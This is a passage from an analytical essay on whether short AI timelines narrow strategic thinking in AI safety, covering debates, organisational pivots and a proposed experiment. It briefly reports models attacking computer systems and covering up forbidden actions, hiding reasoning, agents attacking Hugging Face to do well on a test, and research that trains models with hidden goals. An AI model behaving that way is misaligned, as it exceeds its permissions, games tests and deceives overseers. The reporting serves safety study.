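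The study also does not show how a deadline affects decisions, because deciding fast is different from feeling short of time. All eight firms faced the same turbulent industry, and the faster ones mostly moved quickly without waiting for a deadline to force them.

When deadlines forced the slower firms to decide, their managers behaved much as the narrowing hypothesis predicts. Alpha's chief executive had worked alone on a single product for almost a year. His colleagues rejected it less than a month before the annual meeting, and he then imposed a second product without consulting them, although nobody had seriously analysed it. When Omicron's board pressed its managers to settle on a strategy, the chief executive stopped the group meetings, saw a few vice-presidents separately and then chose an idea of his own that he had never discussed within the firm.

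In both firms one person took control and skipped the analysis, as Staw and his colleagues would have expected. But the deadline also led Alpha's managers to consider a second option, when they had considered only one before. It is clearer that the pressure harmed how the firms chose than that it reduced the number of options they considered.

Believing in short timelines does not give an organisation a deadline for choosing a strategy. It can believe that it has three years left and still put off the choice month after month, as Omicron's managers put off theirs for a year. It then decides in a rush when a grant application is due or the board asks for a plan. Such an organisation would benefit more from starting to compare options early than from having longer timelines.

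## Arguments and first-hand reports from people in AI safety

People in AI safety have argued for years about whether short timelines distort their field's priorities, and some have described their colleagues' behavior. Unlike the participants in the experiments, they hold real beliefs about AI timelines and live with them for years. But most of their arguments are about which projects deserve effort, which is a question of pruning. Only a few people report that colleagues drop ideas without examining them, which would be unjustified narrowing.

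### The case for slower projects

Ord recommends hedging against early AI by giving short timelines somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify, because early AI would arrive when the world is least prepared. He thinks governments and universities do too little of this hedging, but that people already working on AI safety do plenty. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he writes that he suspects people in AI safety underrate work that needs five or more years to pay off, such as foundational research, PhDs, training students and rising through the ranks of a government. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance. Ord did not know what he was talking about, but hundreds of people now work in the field.

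Ord offers only weak evidence that the field neglects work aimed at long timelines. He notes that people call for work aimed at very short timelines much more often, but they might also do so if the field were full of slow projects. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, says it could be interesting to analyse how the field divides its effort between timelines, which suggests he knew of no such analysis.

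Other people's impressions differ from Ord's. In a reply to *Enough about AI timelines*, an essay by the campaigner Holly Elmore (2025), Ozzie Gooen wrote that the large funder Open Philanthropy did not seem convinced of short timelines, because it spent so much outside AI. That spending is little evidence of how it divided its AI money. One reader of Ord's essay complained that people researching problems other than misaligned AI almost never ask how anyone would solve them if timelines were short.

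Ord also argues that considering only short timelines may limit the ideas people think of, which comes closer to a claim of unjustified narrowing. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the US will probably have the same president and the same leading AI companies. By 2035, other companies may lead, unemployment may have reached double digits, and China may have moved ahead in chips. Politicians might then accept AI laws that have no chance today. Someone who pictures only 2028 may take today's politics as fixed and never think of such laws. Ord concludes that taking long timelines seriously should broaden people's sense of which plans could succeed.

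Ignoring such policies may be harmless for someone with good reason to expect AI by 2028, because the policies would come too late. But politics can change quickly, for instance after a serious accident. If nobody has thought of a proposal by then, the field misses an option that was feasible even on short timelines.

### The case for concentrating on short timelines

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with many of Ord's points but replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. He estimated about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He also thinks people have more leverage if AI comes early, because fewer people will have worked on the problem, the danger is greater, and plans are easier to target when less has changed.

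Greenblatt argues that plans for the near future are more accurate because it resembles the present, while Ord argues that this resemblance limits which plans people take seriously. Both could be right, in which case an organisation that thinks only about the next three years would make more accurate plans but consider fewer options.

Greenblatt also expects work aimed at short timelines to stay useful if AI takes longer, and thinks work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI arrives sooner. Delaney similarly argues that an organisation that prepared for short timelines has time to make a new plan if AI turns out to be slow, while one that prepared for long timelines may discover its mistake too late.

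Delaney concedes an exception for work that takes many years regardless of funding, such as building a community. Most of the slow work on Ord's list fits this exception. For example, a PhD started in 2032 can't be finished in 2033. So the argument for doing fast work now and slow work later is weakest for the projects Ord thinks the field underrates.

A critic of Greenblatt also doubted that work aimed at short timelines does little harm if AI takes longer to arrive. The critic argued that AI companies have used belief in short timelines to justify building more advanced AI.

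Greenblatt's last reason is that, in his view, planning for short timelines makes it easier to think concretely (in "near mode"), and this helps people avoid some biases. This is almost the reverse of the narrowing hypothesis. He gave no evidence for his claim. Goodman and Malkoc's idea that distant options look more alike offers some support, but nobody in their shopping experiments was in a hurry. A near date could make options easier to tell apart and also make people feel rushed, and it is unclear which effect would be stronger over years of planning.

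Delaney gives reasons to plan for short timelines and reasons to plan for longer ones. For longer ones, he argues that many people in AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence later, and that a future US government may be more willing to regulate AI. He adds that someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain if AI comes soon might do more good by preparing for slower scenarios, where success is still possible. On balance he leans towards planning for short timelines, and suggests using the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived.

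That date is in early 2029 on Kokotajlo's spring distribution and somewhere between 2031 and 2038 on Ord's, so two people who follow Delaney's rule could reject quite different projects. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and accepts that people should in theory weigh every timeline by its likelihood.

### Forethought's estimates of leverage

The most detailed estimate of leverage is more mixed than Greenblatt's. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill distinguish work that reduces the risk of an AI takeover from work that makes the future better if no takeover happens, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to seize power. They think work against takeover probably has its greatest leverage if AI research is fully automated in 2 to 10 years, and work on improving the future probably has its greatest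 leverage if this takes 10 years or more.

Work on improving the future does more good if an AI takeover is unlikely, just as preventing a takeover does more good if the world would otherwise flourish. MacAskill and Taylor expect takeover to be less likely on long timelines, because people will have had more time to work on preventing it and AI will probably improve more gradually once it automates its own research. This favours work on improving the future if timelines are long, although they are unsure whether the future would be easier to improve in that case.

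For work against takeover, they needed to estimate how well the future would go without one. They assumed that a very good future requires the world to meet four conditions, and each of them estimated the chance of meeting each condition, given success on the ones before it:

| Condition | Taylor: 2027 | Taylor: 2035 | Taylor: 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | MacAskill: 2035 | MacAskill: 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
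| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Society avoids major failures in working out its values and combining them | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 4.2% |

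The bottom row is the product of the other four. The published figure for Taylor's 2045 scenario is 14%, but her estimates multiply to 16%. With that correction, preventing a takeover is worth about 60–75% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one, instead of the published 58–93%. The main reason given for the lower value in 2045 is that China and other authoritarian countries would probably have more influence in that scenario.

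Their estimate that the 2035 scenario is worth 30–50% more than the 2027 one rests mostly on the last two conditions, which are also the hardest to assess. The first two alone would make 2035 worth only 4–6% more. Taylor describes her numbers for the last two as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the final one. They also say they could easily have rated 2027 higher on another day, and they consider the method more important than the result.

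The table leaves out how much anyone can reduce the risk of takeover in each scenario. MacAskill and Taylor expect that on short timelines the field will lack skilled people rather than money, because it would be hard to train enough researchers or start enough projects to spend tens of billions of dollars by 2027. An experienced researcher can begin immediately, but a foundation has more good ways to spend its money if advanced AI doesn't arrive until 2035, perhaps including paying for AI systems that do safety research.

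A researcher also needs to consider how likely each scenario is, which MacAskill and Taylor deliberately set aside. Suppose she could cut the risk of takeover by two percentage points in the 2027 scenario but only one in the 2035 scenario. On Taylor's numbers, the 2027 reduction is worth 0.42 points (2 × 0.21) and the 2035 reduction is worth 0.27 (1 × 0.27). If the scenarios are equally likely, she should aim for 2027. If she thinks 2035 is twice as likely, the value of the 2035 reduction doubles to 0.54 and she should aim for that instead.

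These arguments are about which strategies to drop, and they suggest that the field as a whole should keep pursuing a wide range. If everyone planned for 2027, funders and people trying to improve the future would probably be working on the scenario in which they have less influence.

### Plans that people dismiss too quickly

Some people report seeing dismissals that would count as unjustified narrowing. In a 2019 online discussion about whether people exaggerate how soon AI will arrive, one participant wrote that "but timelines are short" was a very common reply to long-term proposals. According to this participant, the people who said it expected to have 5 to 25 years, yet most of them planned at most two years ahead and avoided learning how to make longer plans.

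Many of these people were rejecting proposals that would have fitted within their own timelines. A ten-year plan is often feasible for someone who expects AI in 15 years. But the report is weaker evidence about today's organisations, because many of them expect AI much sooner, so a ten-year plan might finish too late. The participant also came to think that people in general fail to think long-term, not just people in AI. If so, short timelines may be only an excuse, and people would find another if their timelines lengthened.

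Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a group that protests and lobbies for a pause in frontier AI development, described a similar habit in 2025. She says people give up on projects that might work, because the projects would not reach their full effect until 2029, and then spend months looking for a faster project that turns out to be worse. They treat the median of their timelines as the date after which nothing counts. This ignores the chance that AI comes later and the good a project does before it reaches its peak. A protest movement, for example, can attract attention and members long before it is at its largest.

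Elmore also reports that several people looking for career advice told her that a PhD was "obviously" ruled out, as if they could achieve nothing until they finished it. She thinks a PhD student has the time and some authority to organise other students. These people had considered a PhD, but if she is right, they were wrong to judge it only by what it would let them do afterwards.

Elmore has a stake in this argument. Her example of abandoned projects came from PauseAI itself, where some supporters thought protests took too long and wanted to go viral on social media instead. But some people who disagree with her about the value of forecasts have noticed related problems. The commenter tlevin, who argued that better forecasts would be very useful, agreed that people plan too much around a median year. Benjamin Todd thought many people should reassess their plans now that timelines have shortened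 in recent years, but not from month to month. He added that investing in skills or building an organisation can increase someone's leverage about tenfold. That gain would be worth pursuing even with only a 20% chance of arriving in time.

Another participant in the 2019 discussion said that desperate people who believe only a long shot could help may stop checking whether their plans could succeed. The participant advised people to first find any plan that would work at all, then try to make it work in the time available. This order could prevent some unjustified narrowing, such as overlooking a smaller, faster version of a slow plan.

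### Treating AI risk as an emergency

Anna Salamon, who was already working on AI safety in 2008, describes another way people might lose options. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Salamon (2022) asks when it makes sense to sacrifice sleep, friendships, hobbies or wide reading for an urgent cause. The answer depends partly on how long the emergency will last. Skipping sleep may help someone who has five hours, but not someone who has a year.

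The other is whether she knows how to solve the problem. Someone who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage might reasonably take a mind-numbing job with long hours, because she knows money will solve the problem. Without an accurate idea of what will help, she is better off keeping her general abilities, since one of them may be what she needs. Salamon thinks AI safety is in this position. In the comments, she said people should probably keep their hobbies and deep interests even if AI is only five years away.

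Salamon was writing mainly about burnout, but a number of people had told her that AI safety, or the wider effective altruism movement, had made them lose their hobbies or serious intellectual interests. People who read less widely and try fewer things may also have fewer ideas about strategy. An hour-long experiment would miss this effect because it would happen gradually, without anyone feeling rushed.

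She also repeats a friend's complaint about a gathering of prominent effective altruists. In the friend's caricature, guests asked each other which of 30 organisations they worked for and discussed the details of those organisations' plans, although they all agreed that none had more than a 0.1% chance of saving the world. Together, the 30 would have had at most a 3% chance, but almost nobody talked about what else might work. Although this is a second-hand joke, it gives a better description of a field that considers too few options than most of the serious arguments do.

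Several commenters objected to Salamon's reasoning. Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued that a high rate of burnout might be acceptable. He said that some people are good enough for a safety job only if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week, and that losing them later matters less if many more people will want to do the work by then. Salamon conceded that long hours would probably produce more if safety depended on a particular engineering project and a person's contribution mattered for only a year or two. Someone who believes both could therefore reject her advice without disagreeing with her principles.

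Ben Pace thought Salamon had overestimated what people do with their free time, and that much of it makes them happier or more popular without making them more capable. The commenter steven0461 asked how an hour of Egyptology or motorcycle repair would help more than an hour of thinking about AI risk, and complained that Salamon had not tried to explain. The nearest thing to an example came from a commenter who observes the Jewish Sabbath. While offline that Saturday, they had read a random paperback and got an idea for a potentially important, neglected problem. This one story does not show that broad interests usually lead to better strategies.

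Rob Bensinger loved the post but felt that it pushed readers in one direction, when many need to hear that they could take on more. He also disliked treating AI risk and ordinary life as separate. Parents who want their children to live long and happy lives already have a reason to care about AI, so working on it doesn't have to mean giving up their other goals.

In a later review, Pace wrote that the post had made him notice how attractive he finds emergencies. In a fire, every move is forced, so he does not have to make difficult choices or take responsibility for much else. If other people feel the same way, some may be drawn to short timelines because such timelines make strategy seem simpler. People with short timelines would then consider fewer options, even if their timelines were not the cause.

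### Reasons to keep or add options

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) argues that slow research may be worth doing even if humans would not finish it before AI transforms the world. Such research usually seems pointless on short timelines, but if AI systems become able to do alignment research, humans could give them unfinished theories to develop. The more progress humans have made, the better they could direct the AI towards useful questions, and the less they would have to rely on its judgement about what to study.

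Nesov thinks this applies especially to decision theory and agent foundations, the mathematical study of how agents reason and pursue goals, which might take decades to become practical through human effort alone. His argument doesn't depend on long timelines, because he considers partial progress useful in itself. It has become more relevant since METR reported that AI was probably speeding up research at Anthropic. But if AIs that can do research arrive sooner, humans have less time to prepare work worth giving them.

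Nikola Jurkovic replied that researchers who adopt this plan should build credibility with AI companies, whose leaders may decide what research AIs do, and postpone projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes the engineering easy. John Wentworth thought the leaders' views would matter little, because outsiders could use publicly available models. Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies might keep most of their computing power for themselves. Other commenters objected that nobody should trust an AI to do this research unless they already know that it is aligned.

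The commenter Charbel-Raphaël estimated that short timelines still make long-horizon research about ten times less useful, because the same people could be testing current systems or working on policy. He also suspected that theorists might like Nesov's argument because it gives them a reason to continue their work. But even if his estimate is right, an exceptional theoretical project could be more useful than an ordinary quick one. Nesov's argument is therefore a good reason to examine slow projects before rejecting them, although most might still prove less useful than quick ones.

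Short timelines can also make people reconsider more drastic measures. In *Import AI 405*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes this happening to him (Clark, 2025). Until then, he had supported policies that would be useful whenever powerful AI arrived, such as independent testing organisations and better monitoring of AI's effects on the economy. But he had become increasingly worried that it might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and thought these policies would almost certainly not be enough if it did.

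He listed three measures that might make sense on very short timelines but that people might regret if AI took longer. One was to impose such strict security on AI companies that working there became extremely unpleasant. Another was to require outside testing of every model before release. The third was to publicise specific ways of misusing AI, which could get policymakers' attention but could also inspire such misuse, or make the warnings look foolish if nothing happened.

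Whether a measure such as mandatory testing is worthwhile can depend on how likely AI is to arrive soon. Suppose mandatory testing would do three times as much good if AI arrived soon as harm if AI arrived late. It would then be worth adopting if the chance of early arrival were above 25%. Someone whose estimate of that chance rose from 10% to 40% should therefore switch from opposing mandatory testing to supporting it.

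Clark did not commit to any of the three measures, and some critics read the passage as an argument against regulation. None of the measures was new, and he compared the likely backlash against mandatory testing to the previous year's debate over SB 1047, a California AI bill. The passage is therefore evidence that short timelines can lead people to reconsider politically difficult options, but not that they help people think of new ones.

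### What self-reports can show

Self-reports are more useful for finding options that people dropped than options that nobody thought of. People can often say whether a colleague dismissed an idea because there was no time for it, but they cannot list ideas that never occurred to them. The car mechanics who missed most of the possible faults still thought their lists were complete, and AI safety strategists could make the same mistake.

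First-hand reports are also a poor guide to how common a problem is. When Howie Lempel asked Salamon how many people had lost serious hobbies or interests, she could easily name five who had told her so without being asked. She suspected the same of about 20 others, partly by guesswork. That would be between 2.5% and 12.5% of the people she knew in the field if she knew 200, or between 0.5% and 2.5% if she knew 1,000. Another commenter, Laura B, asked whether the same people would have worn themselves out in any other job. Salamon agreed that a more detailed picture of the causes would be good.

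People's conclusions also tend to suit the work they have chosen. Ord, who co-founded an organisation that has grown for 17 years, recommends more slow projects, and Elmore, who organises protests, thinks people give up on protests too soon. They may have chosen this work because they were right about its value, but agreement between people with different views is better evidence. The complaint about planning around a single year is therefore more credible than most of the others, because Elmore and tlevin both make it. But it is about how people judge their options, not how many they think of.

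Even careful people can misjudge how their timelines affect them. Around 2016, Salamon wanted a child but decided to wait because she thought timelines were short and she could contribute to AI safety. She examined her feelings at length and consulted people she trusted, most of whom thought the decision was sound. A few years later, it still seemed to have worked. She now believes it contributed to a depression that she found very hard to notice. She had difficulty caring about anything and found it easier to go through the motions of trying. This explanation could also be mistaken, because she was looking back over several years and cannot know how she would have felt had she not waited. But her experience is a reason for caution when people say that short timelines have not affected their thinking.

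## What AI safety organisations did as forecasts shortened

When an organisation changes course, it often publishes what it will stop doing and why. These explanations depend less on memory than many first-hand reports do, because staff write them at the time, but they are also meant to persuade.

Five changes since 2024 are relevant to whether strategic thinking has narrowed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, moved from research to campaigning. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, concentrated on AI. Google DeepMind and Anthropic each redirected a team working on *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development, an idea he had previously rejected.

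| Who and when | Gave up or cut back | Took up or expanded | Role of timelines in the stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2024 | Most technical alignment research | Public communication, policy, research on governing AI | Indirect |
| 80,000 Hours, 2025 | Most new work on problems other than AI | Helping people work on AI | Explicit |
| Google DeepMind team, 2025 | Explaining networks completely | Practical safety problems | Explicit, but one reason among several |
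| Anthropic team, 2026 | Explaining networks completely, as its main goal | Monitoring models and investigating misbehaviour | Secondary at most |
| Amodei, 2026 | Opposition to slowing AI | A plan for slowing it | Mixed with new evidence of danger |

### Two interpretability teams

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years on a long-term plan to explain neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts that people can understand and working out how the parts interact. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it still does some basic science.

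The reasons Lindsey gives first are about today's models. Some have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing their reasoning down, which makes misbehaviour harder to catch. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. Although people with short timelines would naturally want results within 18 months, a team that expected transformative AI in 2045 would have had most of Lindsey's reasons to change.

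Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) discusses timelines directly. The team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now starts from a problem that matters for safety and measures progress on a *proxy task*, a test on current models that stands in for the team's real goal. In one such task, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to discover it.

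Part of the reason was a disappointing result with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into components people might be able to interpret. The team spent much of 2024 on them and predicted that detectors built from these components would work better on unfamiliar data, but the detectors mostly did not. That result would be a good reason to do less of this work whether timelines were short or long.

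Nanda and colleagues also think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is likely enough within two to five years that they "particularly value" work that would help within that time. But they would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because they think researchers who lack it easily fool themselves. So their timelines affect which projects they prefer but have little effect on their method. People can be wrong about their own reasons, but saying which conclusions would hold under a different forecast is still more informative than just listing timelines among the reasons.

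This looks more like a justified choice than unjustified narrowing, because the DeepMind team had worked on the option it dropped, published its reasons, and answered the objection that undirected research produces the biggest breakthroughs. Nanda and colleagues think the objection might be right, and report that their own team disagrees about how much undirected research to do. They want part of the field to continue it, but expect that too many researchers already choose it because they enjoy it.

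One of the team's rules could still lead it to drop good options too early. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is promising, and drops it if it sees no promise. Short first looks let a team examine more ideas, which the search models support, but an idea that needs three months to show any promise would always look like a failure after two weeks. Nanda and colleagues partly allow for this by letting researchers extend the period once and accepting that some areas, such as designing new kinds of network, need longer.

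One commenter on the post came close to stating the narrowing hypothesis, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years, and "the sense of scarcity and tension that would give rise to". But the commenter mainly blamed a habit of looking for small improvements, which they suspected had spread from the effective altruism movement. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

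A third commenter complained that ambitious interpretability had dominated for years because of a "genius worship culture". If the field was already concentrating on one approach, moving away from it may have made the field's research more varied.

The two teams' decisions are not independent evidence, because Nanda and colleagues thank Lindsey for commenting on their post and influencing their thinking. Other researchers were also moving the same way, and the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists "pragmatic interpretability" as a separate research agenda. If every team leaves the slow work to others, the field could lose an option that each team thinks worth keeping, even though no team made a mistake on its own.

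### MIRI and 80,000 Hours

In an April 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that its new top priority was public communication and policy change. It had become more pessimistic about humanity solving alignment "in time", and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) says the objective is to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. A member of MIRI's communications team later wrote that alignment research continued, "though much less than before", and that MIRI had a new technical governance team.

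MIRI could have lost hope that researchers would solve alignment "in time" because it expected dangerous AI sooner or because it expected alignment to take longer. Suppose it had expected researchers to solve alignment in 20 years and dangerous AI to arrive in 25. It would lose hope if its forecast for AI fell to 10 years, but also if its forecast for alignment rose to 40. Only the first change would be a case of shortening timelines. MIRI's greater hope for government agreements is a separate, political reason.

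MIRI cut back one kind of work and took up several others, so its options changed more than they shrank. The field probably became more varied, because more groups were doing alignment research than arguing for a worldwide shutdown. But Duleba writes that MIRI believes nothing less than a shutdown will prevent disaster, and an organisation that confident has little reason to look for alternatives, whether its timelines are short or long.

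One reader of MIRI's announcement wondered whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment could switch to policy work. Many organisations face the same constraint. They may omit a strategy because nobody on staff could carry it out, and someone reading the final plan couldn't tell whether it was omitted for that reason or for lack of time.

80,000 Hours gave timelines as a reason much more clearly. In March 2025 it wrote that AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, that the risks were significant and that people had done fairly little to reduce them, so it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on AGI. The version of the announcement on its own website, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), calls AGI plausible "within the next decade". Someone can find AGI plausible by either date without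 putting much probability on the next five years. If 80,000 Hours would make the same choice with either date, it only needed to think that AGI might come soon.

80,000 Hours kept its existing material on other problems available. According to *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a critical forum post, roughly 80% of the organisation's new podcasts and other content would be about AGI, and other organisations might have to cover problems such as nuclear risk and biosecurity. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours wrote that it had "narrowed" its primary focus.

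The organisation therefore covered fewer problems, but its thinking may not have narrowed. It had considered covering a wider range and knew that the change might drive away some of its usual audience. It also launched a video programme and restarted its headhunting, so it was trying more ways to reach people.

The commenter untanglerfish suggested that 80,000 Hours promise to return to its broader focus if AI investment fell below a set amount, or if models failed to reach a set benchmark by 2030. Such a promise would also help outsiders work out why the organisation had narrowed its focus. If its timelines lengthened and it kept the narrower focus, short timelines were probably not the main reason for keeping it.

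### Slowing AI down

In 2022 the researcher Katja Grace complained, in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, that people who worried about AI had hardly considered trying to slow it. Four years later, the heads of leading AI companies were publicly discussing a slowdown. If shorter timelines caused this change, they added a major option to those being considered.

Slowing AI was a familiar idea well before the forecasts of 2026. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. *Coordinated Pausing*, written later that year, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that AI companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The experts were responding to a statement someone else had written, so the survey does not show that they would have thought of a pause on their own.

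The pause letter appeared about four months after ChatGPT, which shortened many people's timelines. ChatGPT also made AI famous and gave politicians a reason to care about it. Either effect could have led people to take a slowdown seriously, as could arguments like Grace's.

In October 2025 signatories to a new statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. *Pause Advocacy*, an online reference page, quotes Anthony Aguirre, director of the Future of Life Institute, as warning that "time is running out". He estimated that superintelligence could arrive within one to two years. In this case short timelines did accompany a more drastic proposal than a six-month pause.

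Amodei's change of mind is easier to follow because he wrote about it as it happened. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would continue. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) judged the essay's remedies more valuable than its warnings. By June, Amodei wanted the government to block or reverse the release of models that failed safety tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for a slowdown.

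His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may improve. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five, including a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

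Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to do well on a test. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

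A new forecast for powerful AI does not seem to have prompted Amodei's call for a slowdown. Redwood Research notes that in March 2025 Anthropic was already telling the US government to expect powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and that Jack Clark confirmed roughly the same view that September. But the end of 2026 was 21 months away when Anthropic gave its forecast, and less than four months away when Amodei called for a slowdown. A forecast could therefore create more pressure each year even if its date never changes, and researchers who looked only for changes in forecasts would miss this.

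Amodei had also known for years about the option of slowing AI. He writes that it made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them in the extra time. He thinks an extra year or two would be very useful with today's models. His case shows how events can lead someone to reconsider an option they had rejected, but not whether a close deadline helps anyone think of a new one.

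Commercial interest is another possible explanation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race, had reported two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may benefit from rules that keep its rivals from catching up. But a slowdown could also disappoint investors who are paying for fast growth, so it is not obvious whether one would have served Anthropic's interests.

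OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response to the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. An organisation with long timelines would also have had good reason to stop and investigate.

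In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support work on the technical and political tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). No company can safely slow down alone if its rivals won't, so the signatories were trying to make a known option usable before anyone had to decide whether to choose it.

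Some frontier lab employees gave short timelines as a reason for urgency. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who thought the work was urgent because many experts consider an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, plausible within two years. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, made an argument that works on almost any timeline. He wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

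Neel Nanda, the DeepMind post's first author, signed too. He had recommended moving researchers away from slow, ambitious work, but he also wanted governments to have an option they currently lack. The range of his team's research shrank while the range of policy options he supported grew, so looking at only one of them would be misleading.

### Data on the whole field

These cases are all prominent changes, and organisations that keep doing the same work rarely announce it. Researchers would also need information about ordinary organisations to find out whether belief in short timelines has narrowed the field's strategic thinking.

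Reviews of research agendas are a useful start. For pragmatic interpretability, the *Shallow Review* describes how the work is supposed to improve safety, names some of the people involved and estimates how many work on it. Comparing such reviews from year to year could show whether the field has narrowed, but counting the agendas would not be enough, because their number can grow while the work becomes more concentrated. For example, a field might have 20 agendas with equal numbers of people, and two years later have 30, with half its people on one agenda and the rest spread evenly over the other 29. A standard measure of concentration, which divides 1 by the sum of the squared shares, gives the equivalent of 20 equal agendas at first and about four later.

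Funding figures can be misleading in a similar way. If a field's funding rises from $50 million to $150 million and spending on slow projects rises from $10 million to $15 million, the slow projects' share falls from 20% to 10% even though they have more money. Whether that counts as neglect depends on how much more they could have used well.

Neither kind of data would show what people believe about timelines. A survey could cover researchers' forecasts, their current projects and the alternatives they considered. The same people would need to answer it at least twice, because a single round could not distinguish people who chose quick projects because of short timelines from people who adopted short timelines after joining a team that does quick projects.

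It is hard to infer people's beliefs from public actions such as signing *Pacing the Frontier*. According to figures Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8% of employees at Anthropic had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Anthropic's rate may be higher because its staff expect transformative AI sooner, but it may also be higher because their chief executive had signed or because colleagues asked them to. The percentages also cover all employees with LinkedIn profiles, most of whom may not work on safety.

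### Why the record leaves the cause open

AI's capabilities affect both forecasts and plans. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's software. This capability is a reason to expect transformative AI sooner. It also means that some projects need far fewer resources, and it creates new safety problems to study, so an organisation might change its plans even if nobody there had a view about timelines. Short forecasts and new plans would then appear together even if neither caused the other.

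It is hard to tell from timing alone whether shorter forecasts led organisations to change course. METR's assessment in November shortened several forecasts, but it was also evidence about what AI could do, so an organisation that changed course the following week might have been reacting to the forecasts or to the evidence itself. Organisations also announce changes late. Nanda and colleagues, for example, were describing a shift that had taken place over the previous year.

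Public documents also leave out most of the options that an organisation did not choose. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is more detailed than most. It archives safety goals that the company has completed or substantially changed, with their original wording and target dates. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a better system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards by January 2027, and it finished in October. The archive includes the outcome of that goal but not the other goals the company considered in February. Readers therefore cannot tell whether staff rejected an alternative after a week of analysis, dismissed it in a sentence or never thought of it.

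### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could avoid the problem of shared causes by randomly assigning staff from AI safety organisations to different timelines. One group would assume that transformative AI will arrive in 2028, another would assume 2040, and a third would use a broad distribution such as Ord's. Each person would see only one version, which would make the purpose of the study harder to guess.

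Participants would then get 45 minutes to list strategies for the same imaginary organisation, including any they would reject, with their reasons. The researchers would keep everyone for the full time, since people who feel rushed may stop early. Afterwards, participants would rate how rushed they felt.

The researchers would combine all the lists, add strategies suggested by outsiders and remove any dates that revealed which group a list came from. Raters who didn't know which group an idea came from would sort the ideas into distinct kinds of strategy, using rules fixed in advance. A separate panel would judge which kinds were worth considering under each arrival date.

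The panel's judgements are necessary because the 2028 group ought to list fewer slow strategies. In this invented example, the full list contains 36 strategies worth considering if AI arrives in 2040, but only 24 if it arrives in 2028:

| Group | Strategies worth considering | Number of these an average person lists | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 36 | 9 | 25% |
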